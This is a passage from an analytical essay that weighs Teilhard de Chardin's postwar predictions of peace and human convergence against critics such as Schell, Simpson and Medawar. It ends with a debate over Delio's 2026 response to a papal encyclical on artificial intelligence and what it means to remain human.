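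This argument depends on the convergence he had defended elsewhere, and it proves less than he wanted. Competitors who depend on one another have a reason to cooperate, but they may still fight over the terms. In many civil wars, the opposing sides share a language, an economy and a government.

Teilhard answered the objection from free will with a statistical argument. Individuals may resist the general movement, but he held that human liberties taken together cannot err, and that the Earth is more likely to stop turning than humanity is to stop unifying. He called people "thinking molecules", and the comparison with a gas helps to explain his confidence. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the pressure of the gas stays steady because the motions of billions of molecules average out.

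Averages are reliable in this way only when no single member can change the whole, and with nuclear weapons a single member can. In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book warning of nuclear war, Schell (1982) compared the nuclear powers to people in a room with one bomb large enough to kill them all. Each person holds a switch that can set it off, and if one of them presses it, everyone dies, however sensible the others are.

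*Faith in Peace* ends by qualifying its certainty about peace. Unless people share an ardent faith in the future, Teilhard wrote, their attempts to unite "shall only fail". He may have meant that the species is certain to succeed in the long run, though any one generation might not. He also had a practical reason to sound sure, because he believed that people who predict another war help to provoke it. That is a reason to encourage an anxious public, but it does not make peace any more certain.

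### Whether anyone can hold research back

In the atom bomb essay, Teilhard had no patience with people who thought the physicists should have destroyed the results of their work. He replied that everyone has a duty to pursue the forces of knowledge and action "to their uttermost end". He added that no power on Earth can stop human thought from following a course it has begun.

The history of the bomb supports him on the second point. Schell, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, agreed that nobody can unlearn how to make them. When the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in 1939 to keep the possibility of a chain reaction from the Germans, many key scientists refused. The United States later failed to keep its monopoly. Schell argued that science differs from art in this respect, because others can study the same nature and will rediscover whatever one researcher hides.

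But Schell separated a discovery from the decision to use it. Physicists could discover that matter holds this energy, but only President Roosevelt could decide to build the bomb. Governments and citizens are in charge of such decisions, and they have sometimes chosen restraint. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had raised radiation levels around the world. France and China did not join and kept testing there for some years, but no country has done so since 1980.

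The duty Teilhard described covered action as well as knowledge, and a bomb test is an action that governments found they could give up. He could fairly answer that the treaty stopped explosions without restricting thought, and that weapons scientists simply moved their tests underground, but this would defend a smaller claim than the one he made.

Whether research *should* go on to the uttermost end is a separate question, which Teilhard answered without giving an argument. Morley (1945), in *The Return to Nothingness*, had described a very different mood three weeks after Hiroshima. Officials had presented the bomb as a triumph of American ingenuity, but Morley found that most people reacted with "unconcealed horror", closer to a sense of sin than to fear of attack. He thought the bomb made the individual look like an insect faced with DDT, and noticed that two of the Allies already meant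 to keep its secret from the third. He ended the essay by asking, "Now what is our purpose for the Power we control?"

Morley complained in that passage that the power had arrived before anyone had agreed on its purpose, though he did not call for research to be suppressed. Teilhard had an answer to the closing question, that power should serve further discovery and the union of minds, but he conceded Morley's point by presenting a final choice between force and love. If humanity still has to decide what its power is for, it has a reason to slow down the most dangerous work until it does.

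### Whether the bomb abolishes war

Teilhard described his first reason for expecting an end to war as one "which we all know and long for", and it was common by then. Lawrence (1945) wrote in *What Hath Man Wrought!*, eleven days after Hiroshima, that the weapon "reduces war to an absurdity". *The Bomb* (1945), an article in the magazine *Politics*, quoted a calculation that 123 planes with one atomic bomb each could match every bomb the Allies had dropped on Europe. Others took no comfort from such figures. *Spires or Tombs*, an editorial in the American Jesuit weekly *America*, doubted that any defence was possible and imagined people living underground on synthetic food. The philosopher Russell (1945) dwelt on the danger to civilization in *The Atomic Bomb*, an article he began three days after Hiroshima.

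Schell later worked out why the weapons might end war without making anyone safe. War settles a dispute by exhausting one side, so it depends on human weakness. Two countries with large nuclear arsenals would both perish before either was exhausted, so neither could win. Even a conventional war between them is too dangerous, because the losing side would still have its bombs. War between such powers can therefore no longer settle a dispute, and they are left to choose between peace and annihilation. Teilhard saw that the weapons made war senseless and concluded that it would stop, but Schell recognized that people can still do something senseless, especially by accident or in the belief that they are defending something else.

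The record since 1945 gives Teilhard some support. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, 81 years ago, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly. But there were close calls. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. China and the Soviet Union clashed along their border in 1969, which Schell overlooked when he claimed that no two nuclear powers had fought even conventionally. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025. Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) quotes the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) as finding that India struck air and missile bases likely to have nuclear-related roles, and that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

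Eighty-one years without nuclear war is also weaker evidence of a stable peace than it looks. If the risk had been a steady 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period, so the record is also consistent with a dangerous peace and moderate luck.

Conventional war is plainly still possible. According to *UCDP*, a release from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. They include wars involving Russia and Israel, which both have nuclear weapons. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries, also a record, with more than 255,000 deaths. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) gives about 244,600 deaths, the most since 1994. Gunnarsson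 (2026), in *UCDP*, reported that around 76,500 people died in one-sided violence, over five times as many as the year before, although deaths in fighting between non-state groups fell to their lowest since 2013. These totals exaggerate the long-term trend because the world has far more people and more states than in 1946, but they do not suggest that humanity is losing its taste for war.

Teilhard's best reply is that he was writing about a very long process and expected violent upheavals on the way. He could add that shared research creates bonds. American and Russian crews went on living together on the International Space Station after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But their cooperation did not prevent the invasion, and the same countries employ many other scientists to improve their weapons. If every new war counts as a temporary upheaval, it is hard to see what could count against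 his prediction.

### From a need to its fulfilment

These arguments rest on a single inference. Teilhard wrote in 1947 that ethical principles had become "a condition of survival for the human race", and from this he concluded that evolution acquires morality in order to continue. As a palaeontologist, he had more reason than most to doubt this, because the fossil record is full of species that died out for lack of something they needed. He relied on the further belief that nothing can prevent the universe from succeeding.

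Schell accepted that survival now depends on restraint but drew the opposite lesson, that because nothing guarantees restraint, people have to bring it about by disarming and finding a way to settle disputes without violence. He admitted that this was incompatible with national sovereignty and left the practical steps to others, much as Teilhard had left them to technicians. But Schell treated success as a choice people could fail to make, which is close to what Teilhard himself had written in 1920.

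Schell could also be too certain. He warned in his book that a holocaust would come, "if not today, then tomorrow", unless the world got rid of its nuclear arsenals. More than four decades later, the arsenals remain and no nuclear holocaust has happened.

The reduction of those arsenals could be Teilhard's strongest evidence. Schell counted some fifty thousand warheads in 1982. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the total for January 2026 at 12,187, about a quarter as many. Governments recognized a danger that their own inventions had created and reduced it, which is roughly how he expected technical progress to lead to moral progress. But SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert. It expects the total to start rising, as Russia and the United States dismantle old weapons more slowly and nuclear states deploy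 new ones faster.

Each generation has to renew the restraint that keeps the bomb unused, because the knowledge of how to build it is permanent. This makes Teilhard's long timescale a problem for his argument. If the chance of a war that ended civilization stayed at only 1 in 10,000 each year, humanity would have about 1 chance in 22,000 of avoiding such a war for the next 100,000 years, and he expected the ascent to take longer than that. The long timescale would help his case only if the risk kept falling towards zero, which would require the moral progress he took to be assured.

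## Where critics disagree: evolution, freedom and going beyond the human

Teilhard was confident of moral progress because he believed that evolution has a direction. Few leading biologists agreed. At a 1966 symposium on his work, the cancer researcher Van Potter said he wished he could report that George Gaylord Simpson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr, three of the century's most important evolutionists, shared Teilhard's confidence in human progress. The theologian Paul Tillich, whom Stiernotte quotes, did not share this optimism either, but he was convinced by Teilhard's account of evolution in nature, which was the part biologists attacked hardest.

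### Biology or metaphor

The best-known attacks on Teilhard are reviews of a different book, *The Phenomenon of Man*. Simpson, an American palaeontologist who knew Teilhard, reviewed it in *Scientific American* in 1960. Jones, in *The Phenomenon of Teilhard de Chardin*, quotes him as calling Teilhard "a great soul, a kindly man and a subtle mystic". The British biologist Peter Medawar was much harsher in his 1961 review, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*. He called most of the book nonsense and wrote that Teilhard had taken great pains to deceive himself before deceiving others. *The Future of Man* did not appear in English until 1964, so each objection needs checking against its essays.

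Medawar's complaint about measurement applies fully to the essays. Teilhard had written that complexity grows "in geometrical progression", and Medawar replied that complexity is not a quantity that can grow this way. He accepted that a fertilized human egg is "higher" than a bacterium in the sense that it contains richer genetic instructions, and he thought engineers' concept of information could make this reasonably precise. But he saw no reason to treat information as consciousness. Teilhard took a similar step in the essays when he made the nervous system his measure of complexity. Medawar noticed that this choice decides much of the result in advance, since it excludes plants from the comparison and makes insects an awkward case.

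Jones partly defended Teilhard. He thought Teilhard used "science" to mean both ordinary analysis and a more ambitious attempt to see everything as a whole, which relies on analogy, faith and logic where observation stops. This helps to clear Teilhard of dishonesty, but it also means that biology has not established his conclusions. Bernard Towers, an admirer, had called the law of complexity and consciousness a real hypothesis because it allows for intelligent life on other planets. Jones answered that such a general statement has little value, and he could not see how anyone would test it.

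The objection to directed evolution also applies to the essays. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard de Chardin wrote that every animal line before humanity had to evolve "orthogenetically", which he defined as following "a prescribed orientation offsetting the effect of chance". Simpson (1941), in *The role of the individual in evolution*, had already explained why fossils can make evolution look directed. Large populations evolve slowly and leave many fossils, so palaeontologists see steady change in a straight line. Small populations can change much faster, and new body plans probably arise in them, but they leave few or no fossils. The series of fossil horses is therefore a biased sample, and Simpson warned against deriving laws of evolution from it.

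Teilhard's argument about human beings can stand without orthogenesis, because he had conceded that the neo-Darwinians were probably right about life before humanity. Grumett, in *Teilhard de Chardin's Evolutionary Natural Theology*, finds that he defended Lamarckism as fundamental to the human phase of evolution, in which people act on purpose. But people can change their purposes, so if nature has no direction of its own, humanity may stop converging when it no longer wants to.

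Teilhard relied most heavily on biology in *The Grand Option*, an essay written in 1939. He argued that every species reaches a point of socialization, as when single cells joined into bodies and solitary bees into hives, and that humanity had now reached its own. George Gaylord Simpson's biology contradicts this, because most animals never form anything like a higher individual. His clearest example of one that does is *Physalia*, the Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony whose members are so specialized that they have almost lost their separate existence. In *Revisiting George Gaylord Simpson's "The Role of the Individual in Evolution" (1941)*, Nyhart and Lidgard (2021) find that only two vertebrate species, both mole rats, have the fullest form of insect-like colony life.

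By 1947 Teilhard had changed the argument. He now wrote that before humanity, nature had failed to unite anything larger than a family, and he counted the hive and the ant-hill as families. This is closer to the facts, but if humanity is the only species that has ever converged, other species can no longer serve as precedents for how the process ends.

Simpson's 1941 paper, first given as an address in 1940, never mentions Teilhard but is more relevant to these essays than his later review. Simpson was replying to the American physiologist Ralph Gerard and the German palaeontologist Friedrich von Huene, who had both compared the individual in society to an organ in a body. He argued that a group can become an individual only to the degree that its members lose their own individuality. A cell in a human body has lost the independence of an amoeba, but a citizen still has the independence of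 an animal, so a society is an organism only as a figure of speech. He quoted Julian Huxley, who had written in the *Scientific Monthly* in 1940 that a human society has far less individuality than its members, and that this made the analogy between cell and person "almost worthless". Teilhard cited a Huxley lecture from the same journal and year to support his idea of a collective brain.

Teilhard compared people to nerve cells, though he knew that people think for themselves and nerve cells do not. He adjusted the comparison to allow for this difference, while Huxley and Simpson thought it made the comparison invalid. His warnings against naive parallels concern the details, and in the same essay he called humanity "a true super-body". Simpson accepted descriptive metaphors but objected to drawing predictions from them, as Teilhard mainly did with this one.

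Nyhart and Lidgard report that the idea of the superorganism has since returned to prominence in research on insect colonies, alongside a long debate about whether selection acts on groups as well as individuals. Simpson's opening claim that everything in evolution happens to an individual now looks too strict. But only a few members of these colonies reproduce, which is not true of any human society.

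In *What, Then, Is Noosphere Evolution?*, the American philosopher Steve McIntosh (2026) sides with Teilhard in arguing that the development of human culture is real evolution and "not just analogous" to the biological kind, though he says his philosophy is not strictly Teilhardian. He argues that animals have to change their bodies to change their minds, but people can expand their minds through language, art, technology and organizations with little change to their bodies. He also thinks that ideals drive history, and he criticizes popular writers who explain it almost entirely by technology and economics.

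Simpson could have accepted much of this. According to Nyhart and Lidgard, he argued in 1949 that consciousness and culture had made human evolution a new and distinctive kind. The dispute is over whether culture continues a single process that began with the stars. Medawar thought it a mistake to treat genetic and social evolution as two episodes of one continuous process. McIntosh replies that a common structure of emergence ties matter, life and culture together, and that the confirmation of the big bang in the 1960s validated Teilhard's idea of universal evolution. But the big bang shows only that the universe has a history, which need not lead anywhere in particular.

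Even if McIntosh is right, culture could evolve without converging. Latin split into French, Spanish, Romanian and other languages, much as one species splits into several. Teilhard could say that modern communication has reversed the trend, and in trade and science it largely has. But that is a claim about recent history, which analogies with cells and termites can't support.

### Whether unity frees people or absorbs them

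Simpson had a political reason for attacking the comparison between a society and a body. He gave his address in Washington in November 1940, when Nazi Germany had conquered most of Europe, and he believed that biologists were giving totalitarian states a moral excuse. Teilhard had already written about the same regimes in *The Grand Option*, which he dated 3 March 1939, less than two weeks before German troops entered Prague. A French review printed it in 1945.

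Teilhard built the essay as a series of choices. People must first decide whether existence is worth having. Those who think it is can seek fulfilment by withdrawing from the world, as he thought the sages of India had done, or by helping it develop. Those who choose development must then choose between plurality and unity. The pluralist sees a universe that spreads out like a fan, in which individuals pursue freedom and uniqueness in opposition to one another. The "monist", Teilhard's word for a believer in unity, sees a universe that narrows like a cone, in which people fulfil themselves by joining with others.

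Teilhard judged every option by whether it would develop the most consciousness. He rejected pessimism because evolution had already favoured consciousness by producing us. He thought withdrawal was premature, since humanity would have lost something essential if civilization had stopped in the time of the Buddha. Plurality might give a few people moments of great intensity, he argued, but a whole species living for such moments would fall apart. That left unity, which he thought was the only option that could preserve the dignity of living beings. "Therefore it must be true", he concluded, but preserving dignity doesn't make a view true.

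The choice in *The Grand Option* also leaves out a position that many people hold. Teilhard's pluralist is an egoist who treats other people as a threat. Simpson defended individual freedom but was not such an egoist, and he thought human society had advanced through "a growing awareness of the rights of other individuals". People can trade, argue, marry and do research together without forming a single whole or wishing to be left alone.

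Its most troubling sentence describes the totalitarian regimes as "neither heresies nor biological regressions" but in line with the essential trend of the cosmos, whatever their initial defects. Teilhard was describing the monist's view, and later in the essay he rejected what he called the totalitarian principle, so it would be unfair to quote the sentence as his final verdict. But he did believe the regimes had responded to something real, and he had already written, in his own voice, that time would correct their excesses and "no doubt" accentuate their underlying tendencies. The excesses of Nazism instead grew far worse, until foreign armies destroyed the regime.

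Gerard had excused totalitarianism in much the same way. He was outspokenly anti-Nazi, but he expected society to grow into a more integrated "epiorganism", and he called totalitarianism "basically progressive". In his view the Nazis had gone wrong by overspecializing and ruling by force, and he compared them to the extinct sabre-toothed tiger. Simpson pointed out that the sabre-tooths had flourished for at least 30 million years and probably died out only because their prey did. His more serious objection was that a body does run on compulsion. A muscle that did not respond to commands would be useless, and only a diseased eye moves on its own. Anyone who takes society for an organism therefore cannot consistently object to force or the control of thought, and Simpson avoided this problem by giving up the analogy.

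Teilhard also argued that people wrongly see unity and individuality as opposites because they think of crowds, which do smother their members. True union, he wrote, "does not confound; it differentiates". Cells in a body become more varied as they take on different tasks, workers in a society specialize, and friends and lovers discover what is in them only by sharing it. He admitted that in every case except friendship and love, the members also tend to become cogs. He thought this happens because cells and termites unite for material purposes such as feeding and defence. Human beings, he believed, can unite to create a common consciousness, and this would deepen what is most personal in each of them, provided that love brings it about. Without love, he expected only "standardization and enslavement".

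On this point Teilhard and Simpson are closer than their language suggests. Both found the ant-hill repellent as a model for humanity, and by 1949 Simpson was writing that socialization and individualization work together. But Teilhard's reply abandons the biological argument where he needs it. Nearly all his examples from nature show specialization, which makes a part different from its neighbours without making it freer. A liver cell is more specialized than an amoeba and can do much less by itself. Only his examples of friends and lovers support his claim, but friends and lovers choose each other and can part, while nobody could leave a union that included the whole planet.

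Teilhard came closest to a political safeguard in a note on human rights for UNESCO in March 1947. It ends with three principles that he wanted any new charter to guarantee. Individuals have an absolute duty to develop their own personality, and a relative right to circumstances that favour this development. They also have an absolute right not to be deformed by outside coercion, so society may organize them only by persuasion, in keeping with their own gifts and aspirations.

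Teilhard's right against coercion forbids the group to make anyone profess what they believe to be false, however useful the lie might be. No totalitarian state could accept this right, but Teilhard named nobody who would enforce it. He also said that a new declaration of rights could no longer aim to secure the greatest possible independence for the individual, because the unification of humanity was inevitable. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948, is much more practical. It includes the rights to leave any country, refuse to join an association, vote in genuine elections and seek a remedy in court. Teilhard's note contains none of these rights, which protect people from a group that is sure it knows what is good for them. His duty of self-development could even be dangerous if a government decided what counts as development.

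Simpson's alternative has a weakness too. He warned biologists not to carry principles from one field into another, but then declared democratic principles "biologically sound" and totalitarian ones unsound. Nyhart and Lidgard suggest that his science and politics strengthened each other in these years, as they did for his opponents. The case for individual rights would be just as good if evolution had favoured obedience. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), Simpson gave a better reason, which is that individuals are responsible for their own choices and cannot hand this responsibility to a group.

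### Remaining human

The argument about what people should become returned in 2026, when Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* took up artificial intelligence. Sister Ilia Delio, a Franciscan theologian and the founder of the Center for Christogenesis, responded in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026). She summed up the encyclical's answer to what it means to be human in the age of AI in one word, "remain", and called it "too small" for both the tradition the Pope invokes and the moment he addresses.

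She wrote her one-word summary as a critic, and "remain human" can mean two different things. It can mean that people should stay roughly as they are and refuse to develop further, or that they should keep their conscience, freedom and care for one another while everything around them changes.

If the Pope is advising humanity to stop developing, Teilhard is on Delio's side. He thought humanity was still in its infancy, and his argument about the Buddha's time is a good one here. Anyone who wants human beings to stay as they are has to explain why they should stop in this century. People in earlier centuries could have argued for stopping too, and doing so would have left humanity without modern medicine and most of science.

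If the advice is to keep what is personal, Teilhard would have agreed, since he expected the ultra-human to be made of persons and rejected any union that turned them into cogs. Delio seems to agree too. In *The Second Fire*, an essay of October 2026, she describes sitting by the sea and feeling united with everything around her, while the water remained water, the sand remained sand and "I remained myself". She offers this as an example of Teilhard's principle that union differentiates, which she thinks is the key to the present crisis of meaning.

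Delio's emphasis on love fits the essays well, because Teilhard called love "the fundamental impulse of Life" in *The Grand Option*. She goes further when she treats love as a force already present in molecules, quoting a passage from *The Phenomenon of Man* that Medawar had picked out in his review. Medawar objected that Teilhard simply assumed that nothing is ever wholly new, so love had to exist in some rudimentary form among the atoms. Delio says that this inner side of matter cannot be measured from outside and we know it only from experience. That protects the claim from refutation, but it also means nobody can use it to check whether a new technology is bringing people closer to the union she hopes for.

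She finds less support in the essays when it comes to AI. In them, machines free people from work and connect their minds, but the union is between people. By Teilhard's standard, a machine that made everyone cleverer but lonelier would be a step backwards. Someone could therefore accept that humanity should become more than it is and still think AI is the wrong way to get there.

The best reason for caution is that nobody has a reliable measure of "more". Teilhard measured it by consciousness, and Medawar's complaint about complexity applies more strongly here because a mistake might be permanent. People who had changed themselves enough might no longer hold the values they would need to recognize the loss. This is a reason to go slowly, keep changes reversible where possible and let people refuse them.

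Teilhard was ambivalent about people who refuse to go further. In *The Grand Option* he called this refusal "desertion", and in the note on human rights he denied that anyone has a right to remain inactive. Yet in the same note he forbade society to deform people by force, which would protect someone who had thought it over and preferred to stay as they were. Society could still try to persuade that person, but Teilhard did not say what should happen if persuasion failed.
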